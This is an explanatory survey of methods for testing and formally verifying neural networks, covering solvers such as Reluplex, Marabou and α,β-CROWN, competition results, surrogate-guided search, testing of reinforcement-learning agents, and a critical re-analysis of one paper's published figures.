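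*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to more complicated images. It uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, to create test photographs, faces and road scenes. However, generative models limit what a tester can find. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) points out that searching latent vectors changes recognisable features of an image but tends to miss small changes to individual pixels, which can also mislead a network.

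### When an impossible input still matters

An unfair decision about a person who cannot exist harms nobody directly, takes a developer time to study, and may be of little use for repairing the model. Xiao and colleagues retrained networks on unfair cases from different tools, using the same number from each. For a network trained on bank customers, with age as the sensitive feature, changing the customer's age originally changed the answer for 27.9% of real customers. Retraining on SG's cases reduced this to 27.3%, while retraining on LIMI's reduced it to 17.0% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The tools differ in other ways too, but the result fits the view that retraining on unnatural tests mostly affects a network's behavior on inputs it will never receive.

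An invalid input can still matter if someone can choose it. A loan applicant can enter an age of 19 and 25 years of work in an online form, and if that turns a refusal into an approval, the bank has a security problem. Riccio and Tonella make a similar distinction for images. Noise rarely falls by accident on the specific pixels needed to cause an error, so they consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary use.

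Invalid inputs can also come from operator errors and faulty sensors, and Jodat and colleagues argue that a system needs safeguards against them. For a loan network, the natural safeguard is a check that rejects impossible applications before they reach the network. Dola and colleagues suggest a similar filter for images. Once the filter is in place, impossible inputs are good for testing the filter, and the network needs testing only on inputs that pass it.

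Rare inputs are the hardest to validate. DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white that look very different from the training photographs, and the two automated validators rejected all but one of them. People recognised 61% of the images on which they agreed with one another. A model of the data may rate an applicant aged 80 as just as unusual, yet that real applicant has a stronger claim to a fair decision than a typical applicant invented by the generator.

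A tester who finds an impossible pair can often check with little computation whether it points to a real fault. For the two 19-year-olds with 25 years of work, the tester can reduce the work history to one year and rerun the network once on each. If the network still treats them differently, the tester has a valid test.

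## Encoding the network itself instead of a surrogate

Spurious candidates and missed violations both arise because the solver searches a surrogate of the model under test. A bank that trained its own loan network has the weights, so it can encode the network itself as ReLU constraints. Every solution is then a violation on the real network, apart from rounding errors, and "no solution" proves that the network has the property. Invalid tests are still possible because the formula allows a 19-year-old with 25 years of work experience.

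The main obstacle is solving time. In Baheri and Laguna Peralta's experiment, Z3 timed out on some networks with as few as 16 ReLUs. But since 2017, researchers have built solvers specifically for neural networks, and these can handle much larger networks.

### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays fixing each unit as on or off. It first ignores the ReLUs, so a unit's output need not equal the ReLU of its input. This leaves only linear constraints, which the simplex method handles quickly. Reluplex then finds a unit whose output doesn't equal the ReLU of its input, changes one of the two values, and uses simplex to restore any linear constraint that the change broke.

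Take the small network from earlier, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ and $\mathit{score} = h_1 - 2h_2$. To find an input between 0 and 10 with a score of at least 2, the search could go as follows:

1. Start at $x = 0$. Both units output 0, so the score is 0, which is too low.
2. Raise the score to 2. To keep the equation for the score true, raise $h_1$ to 2 as well.
3. The first unit now outputs 2 although its input is 0. Raise its input to 2, which also raises $x$ to 2.
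4. The second unit's input is now −2 and its output is 0, as it should be. All constraints hold, so $x = 2$ is a solution.

The search never had to consider "on" and "off" as separate cases. In larger networks, repairing one unit can break another, and the repairs may loop. Katz and colleagues therefore had the solver split a unit into its two cases after repairing it five times.

Bounds remove many of the remaining cases. If $x$ lies between 0 and 3, the second unit's input lies between −4 and −1, so the unit must be off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough for the bounds to settle the rest. When a branch ends in a contradiction, Reluplex also identifies the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the last three at once without trying their other cases.

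Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex found a solution to each of eight simple queries that had one, usually within ten seconds. Z3 found none in four hours per query. They attribute Z3's failure to its exact arithmetic and its lack of direct support for ReLUs.

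Proofs took much longer. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. Another property failed on 35 networks, but this was acceptable because the networks favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. A confirmed violation can therefore mean that the property was too strict.

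Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version that repairs all the units together rather than one at a time. It adds up how far each unit is from satisfying its ReLU constraint and searches for values that bring this total to zero. If that fails, it splits the unit with the largest effect on the total. After each split, it recalculates the bounds throughout the network, which often settles further units.

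### Calculating bounds before branching

α,β-CROWN, another solver for neural networks, relies mainly on bounds. Suppose we want to prove that the small network's score never exceeds 5 for inputs from 0 to 10. The simplest bounds treat each unit separately. Since $h_1$ is at most 10 and $h_2$ is at least 0, the score is at most 10, which is too loose to prove anything. No single input gives both $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 0$.

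Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on the input. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the line $\alpha(x-4)$ never lies above $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$. The first unit is always on in this range, so $h_1 = x$ and

$$\mathit{score} = x - 2h_2 \ \leq\ x - 2\alpha(x-4) = (1-2\alpha)x + 8\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the limit for inputs up to 10 is again 10. With $\alpha = 1$ it is 8, and with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ it is 4, the true maximum, so choosing a good slope proves the property without splitting a unit.

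α,β-CROWN adjusts many such slopes at once to tighten the bounds. If they are still too loose, it splits a unit and calculates new bounds for each case. The "β" part of the method builds the conditions from these splits into the bounds. The calculations are mostly matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors can do quickly for many branches in parallel.

### How large a network solvers can handle

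The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives solvers the same problems and time limits. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 report lists 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first again on the most recent problems, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 in the main track (94%) and giving one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved and no incorrect answers.

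Solving a problem means either proving the property or giving an input that breaks it. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | suitable advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | safety conditions in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
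| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | same class for similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | same class after small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | same class after small changes to an image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | same class after small changes to an image | 123 of 200 |

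The aircraft network problems each had a time limit of 116 seconds, and they include the property that took Reluplex hours. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. When the input can vary only a little, most units stay on or stay off, and the bounds immediately show which. The transformers are small, simplified versions with only two or three layers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

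Fairness and monotonicity are usually harder to verify than these image properties because they cover all possible applicants and compare two inputs. The overall rate of 94% is therefore weak evidence of how often α,β-CROWN could settle such a property for a large loan network. The controller benchmark is more comparable because its properties cover every state within set limits, but its networks have at most six inputs. Another benchmark, monotonic_acasxu, apparently tests monotonicity on the aircraft networks, and four tools found a violation in all 50 of its problems.

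The choice of problems also affects the rate. Several benchmarks leave out problems that simple methods can solve, which lowers the rate. But α,β-CROWN's developers proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 main benchmarks, so their tool may suit these problems unusually well.

Even so, the aircraft networks have 15 times as many ReLUs as MLCheck's default network surrogate and nearly 50 times as many weights and biases. The surrogate has 20 ReLUs and, for the 13 features of the Adult data, about 270 weights and biases.

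The networks tested in the trojan experiment had about 11,000 parameters, so a tester with their weights might not have needed a surrogate. These networks could be harder to solve than the aircraft networks with five inputs, because more than 90 pixels can take any value. But α,β-CROWN also solved all 100 problems in an artificial benchmark with up to 100 inputs that vary over their full range, so encoding the trojan networks directly looks feasible.

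### How much the weights help in finding violations

As with Z3, finding violations is often much easier than proving that none exist. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the weights to calculate how each input affects the output, then changes the inputs step by step towards a violation. If this fails, it calculates bounds without splitting any units. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs.

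Another entrant, SobolBox, looks for violations using only a network's inputs and outputs. It spreads samples evenly over the allowed inputs and then searches near the highest and lowest outputs. On the 11 benchmarks SobolBox entered, α,β-CROWN found 827 violations and SobolBox found 355. Most of the difference comes from the sentence classifier, where SobolBox found 203 of 662. On the other ten, it found 152 of 165, so finding a violation often didn't require the weights. The competition limits time rather than the number of runs, so these results don't show what SobolBox could find with MLCheck's budget of 1,000 samples.

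Both approaches can miss violations that occupy a tiny part of the input space. One benchmark contains violations designed to be hard for step-by-step searches to find. SuperSimple found none of them, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Generating tests from the network's formula

A tester can also use the network's constraints without searching the whole network. In 2018, Youcheng Sun and colleagues introduced *concolic testing* for neural networks, which alternates between running the network and solving a formula. A run on one input shows which units are on. The tester picks a unit that no test has switched on yet, keeps the units before it on or off as they were in the run, and solves for an input that switches it on. Fixing these settings leaves only linear constraints in the formula, so the solver has no cases to split.

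In the small network, the input 3 turns the first unit on and leaves the second off. To find an input that turns both on, the tester gives the solver the constraints $x > 0$ and $x - 4 > 0$, and the solver could return 4.1. The tester then runs the network on this input and chooses the next unit.

Sharma and colleagues group this work with research on coverage. The formula specifies a change inside the network rather than a violation, so the tester still has to check whether the new output is acceptable. DeepConcolic, the tool whose images Dola and colleagues judged invalid, comes from this line of work.

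*Neuro-Symbolic Execution* (Shen, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) looks for security flaws in ordinary programs by combining an SMT solver with gradient search, which uses a neural network's slopes to decide how to change the inputs. Its tool, NeuEx, trains the network to imitate a piece of code that is hard to analyse and keeps the other conditions as formulas.

In one example, a web server copies two pieces of text into a space for 100 characters. The network learns how the lengths of the two pieces determine the final writing position, and a formula adds the condition for an overflow, which is a position above 99. Solving the network and the formula separately doesn't work well, because an SMT solver might choose lengths of 10 and 20 and a position of 100, while the network predicts a position of 32 for these lengths.

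NeuEx instead turns the formula into a penalty that the search can reduce. For a whole-number position $p$, the penalty could be $\max(0, 100 - p)$. A predicted position of 32 gives a penalty of 68, and increasing the lengths lowers it to zero. The tester can then try the resulting lengths on the real program. NeuEx produced working attacks for 13 of 14 vulnerable programs.

NeuEx uses a neural network as a surrogate for program code and searches the network without having to translate it into a formula. The same search could work on a network under test if its weights are available. But a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

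### Rounding and solver errors

Most solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but deployed networks round after each operation. Suppose a unit adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. The exact sum is 1, so the unit is on. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, so the sum is 0 and the unit outputs 0. If the program adds the two large numbers first, the sum is 1 again. Real networks rarely contain such extreme values, but smaller errors of this kind are common and can vary with the software and hardware.

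The tester can check a reported violation the same way as with a surrogate, by running the deployed network on the input. A proof has no single input to check, so the tester can instead prove a slightly stronger property, such as a score of at least 2.01 where the rule requires 2. This works if rounding can never change the score by more than 0.01.

Many solvers also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues note that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses rounded numbers and regularly measures the accumulated error. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct answers.

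The competition used to allow a small tolerance when checking violations, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One tool could prove the property while another reported an input that only came within the tolerance of breaking it. In 2026, the organisers ran every reported violation in a fixed version of the same software and required its input to meet the conditions exactly. If the output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on how the software does the arithmetic.

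Solvers can also have bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth despite 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with known violations, so a false proof would have been hard to detect.

Marabou can record a certificate while searching for a proof, then verify the certificate with its built-in checker. This guards against errors in the solver's search but not against differences between the exact formula and the deployed network.

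### Choosing between the network and a surrogate

| | Encoding the network | Encoding a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Access required | weights and structure | answers to chosen inputs |
| Models it can test | networks whose operations the solver supports | any model that gives consistent answers |
| Solving cost depends on | the network, the property and the range of inputs | the surrogate, the property and the number of features |
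| A solution is | a violation, apart from rounding | a candidate that may be spurious |
| "No solution" means | a proof, apart from rounding and solver errors | only that the surrogate has the property |

If the weights are available and a solver can handle the network, direct encoding is usually better because it avoids the runs needed to train a surrogate and the surrogate's errors.

A surrogate has an advantage when the system contains more than a network. A loan system might clean the application data with one program, run a network and then apply the bank's own rules. To analyse this system directly, a tester would have to encode all three parts, but they could instead train a surrogate on the system's final answers. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, criticise verification research for concentrating on individual models and neglecting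 the systems around them.

Very large models are difficult for both methods. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters and that their developers often keep the weights secret. A surrogate avoids both obstacles, but a small one is unlikely to imitate such a model well. Even ordinary image classifiers may have too many input features for MLCheck.

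The tester can also combine the two methods by giving a network surrogate to a specialised solver instead of Z3. Sharma and colleagues suggested this as future work in 2021. Since α,β-CROWN can handle aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs, testers may no longer need to limit surrogates to 20. A larger surrogate could copy more complicated behaviour, though training it would probably require more runs of the model under test.

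## Guiding tests with a surrogate and no solver

Even a specialised solver limits which surrogates a tester can use. Dropping the solver removes this limit, because the surrogate then only has to make predictions, which any trained model can do. The tester generates many inputs, computes the surrogate's prediction for each, and runs the model under test only on the most promising inputs. Some methods pick inputs on which several surrogates disagree. Others use a surrogate's estimate of how close an input is to failure, and one picks inputs whose predicted answer changes when the tester slightly damages the surrogate.

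### Testing by committee

Walkinshaw and Fraser objected that the need for a searchable surrogate had ruled out whole families of learning algorithms, and they proposed a replacement from *active learning*, in which a learning program chooses its own training examples. The most useful example is one whose answer the program can't yet predict, but many models give no measure of their own uncertainty. *Query by committee* therefore trains several models on the same data and uses their disagreement as the measure.

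Each round of their method, *testing by committee*, has four steps:

1. Train the committee on all tests so far.
2. Draw 1,000 random inputs.
3. Compute every member's output for each input and measure how far the outputs differ.
4. Run the real program on the five inputs with the largest disagreement, and add them to the tests.

If the members' outputs are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their mean is $\bar x$, the disagreement is the mean absolute deviation

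$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - \bar x| .$$

Walkinshaw and Fraser first tried the standard deviation, but a single wild output often made it large when the other members agreed.

The committee members are small programs produced by *genetic programming*. This method starts with random programs, keeps those whose outputs best fit the data, and recombines and alters them to make the next generation. It maintains a population of slightly different programs, so the committee needs no extra training.

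Their worked example is a program that computes body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. After one round, two of the best evolved programs compute $0.316 \times \text{weight}$ and $\text{height} \times \text{weight} / e^{\text{height}}$. Their outputs for three random inputs are:

| Height (m) | Weight (kg) | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.95 | 50.49 | 16.0 | about 0 |
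| −62.41 | 91.14 | 28.8 | about −7 × 10³⁰ |
| 26.44 | 56.65 | 17.9 | about 0 |

The committee picks an invalid input, a person whose height is minus 62 metres. Models trained on the same data tend to disagree most where they have no data, so choosing tests by disagreement can lead to invalid inputs, just as using a solver can. Limiting the range of each input would help, but Walkinshaw and Fraser deliberately set very wide limits in their experiments so that their knowledge of the programs would not influence the results.

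They tested eight routines from two Java libraries, starting from the libraries' own tests. To measure effectiveness, they made *mutants*, copies of the code with small planted errors. A test kills a mutant if it exposes the error. The table gives the mean number of mutants killed after 60 rounds:

| Routine | Committee | Random | Adaptive random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 447.5 | 442.8 | 442.9 |
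| Binomial coefficient | 30.5 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 55.9 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Error function | 190.5 | 188.6 | 189.3 |
| Gamma function | 208.2 | 206.9 | 205.6 |
| Romberg integration | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Converting a period to weeks | 305.0 | 249.5 | 271.6 |
| Days between two dates | 72.1 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The committee has the highest mean for every routine, but its lead over both alternatives is statistically significant only for the first four, where it ranges from under 1% to 12%. Its leads on the two date routines are larger but less certain. On the conversion to weeks, the committee's median is no higher than that of adaptive random testing, and one unusually successful run accounts for much of its higher mean.

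All three methods ran the same number of tests, which favours the committee because it takes far longer to choose them. Its 60 rounds took an average of 12 hours for the binomial coefficient and 89 minutes for the error function. Random testing could have run far more tests in that time. Walkinshaw and Fraser doubt that it would have caught up on the binomial and sine routines, but they did not check. The committee makes most sense when each test is slow or a person has to check the output.

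None of the eight routines is a learned model, and the method does not look for violations of a property. A tester could adapt it by drawing pairs of applicants who differ only in sex and running the pairs on which the committee members disagree most about whether the decisions match. This would still miss a violation if every member made the same mistake. For example, if the training data contain no sign that the network treats the sexes differently, all ten members may well predict equal treatment, and the tester would then pass over pairs that reveal a violation.

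### Climbing towards a violation

A tester can aim at a property by turning it into a score that rises as an input gets closer to breaking it. Take again the network that refuses loans to group 0 below an income of 31 and to group 1 below 37. It returns only "grant" or "refuse", so a pair of applicants with an income of 20 looks no closer to a violation than a pair with an income of 5. A surrogate trained on these answers can output a probability instead. Suppose it has learned

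$$P_0(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-31)}}, \qquad P_1(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-37)}}$$

for the two groups. The difference $P_0(x) - P_1(x)$ is only 0.00002 at an income of 20, but it is 0.05 at 28, 0.50 at 31 and 0.91 at 34. A program that keeps changing the income in whichever direction raises this score will end at 34, in the middle of the range where the network really is unfair, whereas a solver often returns a value at the edge.

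*Search-based testing* uses such scores to create tests. It starts with some inputs, changes them slightly or combines them, and keeps those that score best. Without a surrogate, each score requires a run of the real system, which can be slow. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) mentions a satellite model that needs about 84 minutes to simulate one day, so a thousand such runs would take about 58 days.

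They classified 14 papers that add a surrogate to this kind of search. The surrogate predicts the score in eight of them, identifies regions from which to draw new inputs in three, and helps choose which inputs to keep in the other three. The methods also differ in when they run the real system. Seven generate tests entirely on the surrogate and run the system only at the end, while three use the surrogate to discard poor inputs along the way. The other four train several surrogates and run the system wherever their predictions differ widely.

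Nejati and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on a different system. The method trains decision trees on the results so far, uses them to find regions with many dangerous scenarios, and continues the search there. The original experiment tested a car's emergency braking and the repeat tested automatic parking, both with a pedestrian in the way. Compared with the same search without trees, the method found 1.8 times more distinct failures in the original and 2.7 times more in the repeat. Two failures counted as distinct if they differed in even one input value, so these totals can include many near-duplicates. On a standard measure of how good the best scenarios were, the method led early in the repeat, but the lead was gone after five hours.

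### A stated property without an SMT solver

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) keeps the loop of solver-based testing but searches the surrogate with a numerical optimiser. Its tool, FalConN, tests control systems whose behaviour unfolds over time.

The user states a property in *signal temporal logic*, which can express rules such as "the speed always stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". Each property has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the system satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. For the speed rule, this is the smallest margin at any moment:

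$$\rho = \min_{0 \leq t \leq 20}\,(120 - v(t)) .$$

If the speed peaks at 113, the robustness is 7. The robustness of "$A$ and $B$" is the smaller of the two values, and the robustness of "$A$ or $B$" is the larger, so a complicated property still gives a single number to minimise.

FalConN trains a neural network to predict how the system's state changes from moment to moment. It then fits a compact formula to the network and looks for control inputs that make the formula's robustness negative. The tester runs the real system with these inputs. If the system still satisfies the property, the tester adds the run to the training data and repeats the process. On problems from a competition for such tools, FalConN needed far fewer runs of the real system than methods that do not model how the system changes over time.

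Replacing the network with a formula loses some accuracy. Kötz and colleagues could have searched the network directly, but they expected this to make the optimisation much harder. There is therefore still reason to simplify the surrogate when no SMT solver is used, though less, because the formula can be nonlinear. However, the optimiser may stop at a local optimum, so failing to find a violation does not prove that even the surrogate has none.

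### Learning from an agent's training failures

Most recent work on neural networks in this area tests *reinforcement-learning agents*, which learn to control something by trial and error. Each test is a starting situation, such as an arrangement of parked cars, and running the test means simulating everything the agent then does.

Such an agent has usually failed many times during training, and the developer may have a log of every attempt. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use this log to train a surrogate without running the agent again. The surrogate in their tool, Indago, is a small neural network that predicts from the starting situation alone whether the agent will fail. They leave out the earliest part of the log, when the agent still acted almost at random and failed nearly everywhere. Failures are rare in the rest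 of the log, so Indago gives them more weight in training.

Indago then searches for the situation with the highest predicted chance of failure. Its *hill climbing* starts with one situation, tries several small changes, keeps the best, and repeats. Its *genetic algorithm* works on many situations at once and also combines parts of them. Both can start from situations in which the agent failed during training. To choose what to change, Indago can calculate how strongly each input value affects the surrogate's prediction. For example, if the car's starting direction has the largest effect, Indago changes that direction. This calculation uses the surrogate's weights, so it doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

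The surrogates were not very accurate. Biagiola and Tonella tested three agents, which park a car, keep a humanoid robot walking, and drive along a track. On held-out parts of the logs, the surrogates did as follows:

| Agent | Share of predicted failures that were real | Share of real failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

For every 100 real parking failures, the surrogate would flag 17, along with about 54 situations that the agent handled. Even so, Indago found 50% more failures overall than *sampling*, an older method that draws many random situations and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. Both methods use the same surrogate, so the improvement comes from the search. Biagiola and Tonella point out that a search only needs the right direction to move in, which a surrogate can provide even if many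 of its yes-or-no predictions are wrong.

The surrogate is easy to replace because nobody has to encode it for a solver. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, replaced the parking surrogate with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The new surrogate did not predict significantly better on two standard measures, but the search found 27.8% more failures with it. As with solver-based testing, a surrogate's accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to how useful it is for finding violations.

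Indago looks only for situations with a high chance of failure, so it can return many versions of the same crash. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) introduced Indago-Nexus, which adds a second goal that each new situation should differ from those already chosen. They grouped the failures by how the agent moved and counted each group as one unique failure. Indago-Nexus found up to 83% more unique failures than Indago for the driving agent and up to 40% more for the parking agent. The second goal could also help solver-based testers, who also get near-duplicates.

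### Old failures counted as new

A search that starts from known failures can return those same failures. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier evaluations had counted such repeats as successes for the search. They also found that many recorded failures were out of date because they had been logged while the agent was still learning. When they reran 4,547 of the logged parking situations with the finished agent, 71 of the roughly 118 recorded failures became passes, and 20 passes became failures.

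They therefore counted only *novel failures*, which are tests that the finished agent really fails and that do not match any failure in the log. They used this count to compare Indago's surrogate and several others with their own *world model*, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will do and how its surroundings will change. Indago's surrogate learns only from the starting situation and final result of each attempt, while the world model also learns from everything recorded in between.

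To score a new situation, DreamTest simulates several possible attempts inside the world model. At each step $t$, the model gives a probability $q_t$ that the attempt ends there and an estimate $y_t$ of how likely that ending is to be a failure. The score for one simulated attempt is

$$\sum_t q_t\, y_t .$$

If an attempt is equally likely to end at step 10, where the probability of failure is 0.2, or at step 20, where it is 0.8, its score is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. DreamTest averages this score over all simulated attempts.

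Every method could run 50 situations on the real simulator. The table shows the mean number of novel failures over ten repetitions, with each surrogate averaging the predictions of ten trained copies:

| Agent | World model with its best search | Best other surrogate and search | Best method without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

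The world model's lead over other surrogates is statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. The gap between using and not using a surrogate is much larger, which is strong evidence that surrogates save runs when a training log is available. However, part of the gap for the driving agent is hard to explain. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks, so 50 similar tracks should produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one. Presumably the random tracks were easier than those in the log.

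Xu and colleagues ran Indago-Nexus only on the parking agent, where it found 5.7 novel failures. When they ran a genetic search with Indago's own surrogate, it found 5.4 with a single copy of the surrogate and 11.2 with ten. Averaging ten copies therefore raised this count more than searching for diversity did, although the count does not measure diversity.

A better surrogate can make a search worse. With the genetic algorithm, the world model led to 36.8 failures per 50 runs for the driving agent, but 33 of them exactly repeated failures from the log. The 3.8 novel ones covered only about one kind of behaviour. Xu and colleagues suggest that the world model located the dangerous region around each known failure so precisely that the search never left it, while the noisier scores of weaker surrogates let it move elsewhere. When they instead ranked 3,000 new tracks by the world model's score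 and ran the top 50, they found 12.2 novel failures covering nearly five kinds of behaviour.

All of these surrogates depend on a log that someone else has already created. The three logs contain about 5,000 to 12,000 attempts each, far more than the 50 test runs. A customer who rents a network has no such log and would have to create one.

### Ranking inputs with mutated surrogates

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* describes a method of testing image classifiers for when the tester has a large set of altered images and wants to run only those the model under test is likely to get wrong. Rahman and Eisty use LeNet-5, a small and fairly old network design, as the surrogate.

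They train it on a few images labelled with the model's answers, then create more training images by *Jacobian-based augmentation*. The Jacobian contains the slopes of the surrogate's outputs with respect to each pixel. In its usual form, the technique moves every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$ in the direction given by the slope:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right),$$

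where $S_c$ is the surrogate's output for the class $c$ that the model under test gave to $x$. If two pixels both have a brightness of 0.5, their slopes are 2 and −3, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the new values are 0.6 and 0.4. These images show where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which helps the tester locate the model's decision boundary.

Rahman and Eisty keep only the new images on which the surrogate and the model disagree. Each of these images corrects a mistake in the surrogate, much like a spurious candidate in solver-based testing. But they have to run the model on every new image to find these, including the images they discard. Training stops when fidelity on a separate set of images passes a chosen threshold or no longer improves. Rahman and Eisty do not report the fidelity they reached or how many model runs it took.

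Rahman and Eisty then make about 100 mutants of the surrogate, each with slightly damaged weights or units. Three kinds of damage worked: adding random noise to the weights, reversing the sign of some units' signals, and swapping units within a layer. Shuffling weights did not, because the mutants behaved almost exactly like the original. An image's *mutation score* is the share of mutants that give it a different class from the undamaged surrogate. If small damage changes the answer, the image is probably close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Rahman and Eisty expect the model under test to misclassify such images more often.

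Running every image on every mutant would take a lot of computation, so they use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They first measure the average mutation score $\zeta$ of ordinary images. The test then compares two hypotheses about an altered image, that its true score is $\zeta + \delta$ or that it is $\zeta - \delta$. If $z$ of the first $n$ mutants change their answer, the standard ratio of the two likelihoods is

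$$\frac{(\zeta+\delta)^z\,(1-\zeta-\delta)^{n-z}}{(\zeta-\delta)^z\,(1-\zeta+\delta)^{n-z}} .$$

With error limits of 5%, the tester selects the image once this ratio reaches 19 and discards it once the ratio falls to 1/19.

Suppose ordinary images have a score of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%. Each mutant that changes its answer multiplies the ratio by 3, and each one that keeps its answer multiplies it by about 0.89. If the first three mutants all change their answers, the ratio is 27 and the tester selects the image. If no mutant changes its answer, the tester discards the image after 27 mutants. The tester ranks images selected after fewer mutants first and discards any that remain undecided at the end.

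### Do the results support the method?

Rahman and Eisty tested two networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on two sets of 28-by-28-pixel images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). They altered the images with two attacks, FGSM and JSMA, and used three kinds of mutant, which makes 24 settings. The three kinds of mutant rank the same eight sets of images, so the 24 settings are not independent tests.

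They conclude that their method "consistently surpasses" the alternatives. They measure this mainly by *fault detection rate*. If a method selects a set $S$ of images, $F_S$ is the set of misclassified images in it and $F$ is the set of all misclassified images, the rate is

$$\frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)} .$$

Averaging their published results gives a less favourable picture. MaxP is a simple method that ranks images by how low the model's highest class probability is:

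| Settings | Mutated surrogates | MaxP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (12) | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.886 |
| JSMA (12) | 0.886 | 0.925 | 0.895 |
| All 24 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.890 |

The method is the best of those tested in 12 of the 24 settings, and it beats MaxP in 13 and random choice in 16. It does well on images from FGSM, but on images from JSMA it is slightly worse than random choice. MaxP has the advantage of using the model's probabilities for every image, but this requires running the model on all of them first, which the new method is meant to avoid.

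Some of the published figures cannot be correct. The rate cannot exceed 1, because $F_S$ is part of both $S$ and $F$. But in one setting random choice has a rate of 1.058, and a method called dropout randomization has 1.003.

The rates are also inconsistent with each other. FGSM made ResNet-20 misclassify about 42% of the MNIST images. Random choice has a rate of 0.871 in one of these settings. A random selection should find about the same share of faults as its share of the images, so it must have contained about 87% of all images. Rahman and Eisty took the same number of images from each method, so every method left out about 13%. Even if all of those were faults, the method would still find 29 of every 42 faults, a rate of 0.69. Yet KDE, a method based on how unusual the network's internal values are, has a rate of 0.18. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and it is unclear how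 many runs their method saves.

Their evidence on the order of the tests is weaker still. They measure it by the average percentage of faults detected, which for $n$ tests with $k$ faults at positions $o_1, \dots, o_k$ is

$$1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_k}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n} .$$

In a random order, the average position of a fault is $(n+1)/2$, so the expected score is exactly one half. The published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which leaves one half unchanged. In the 24 settings, the method scored between 0.494 and 0.505, with a mean of 0.4996. Its ranking therefore placed faults no earlier than a random shuffle of the selected images would have. This contradicts the claim that the method finds faults faster.

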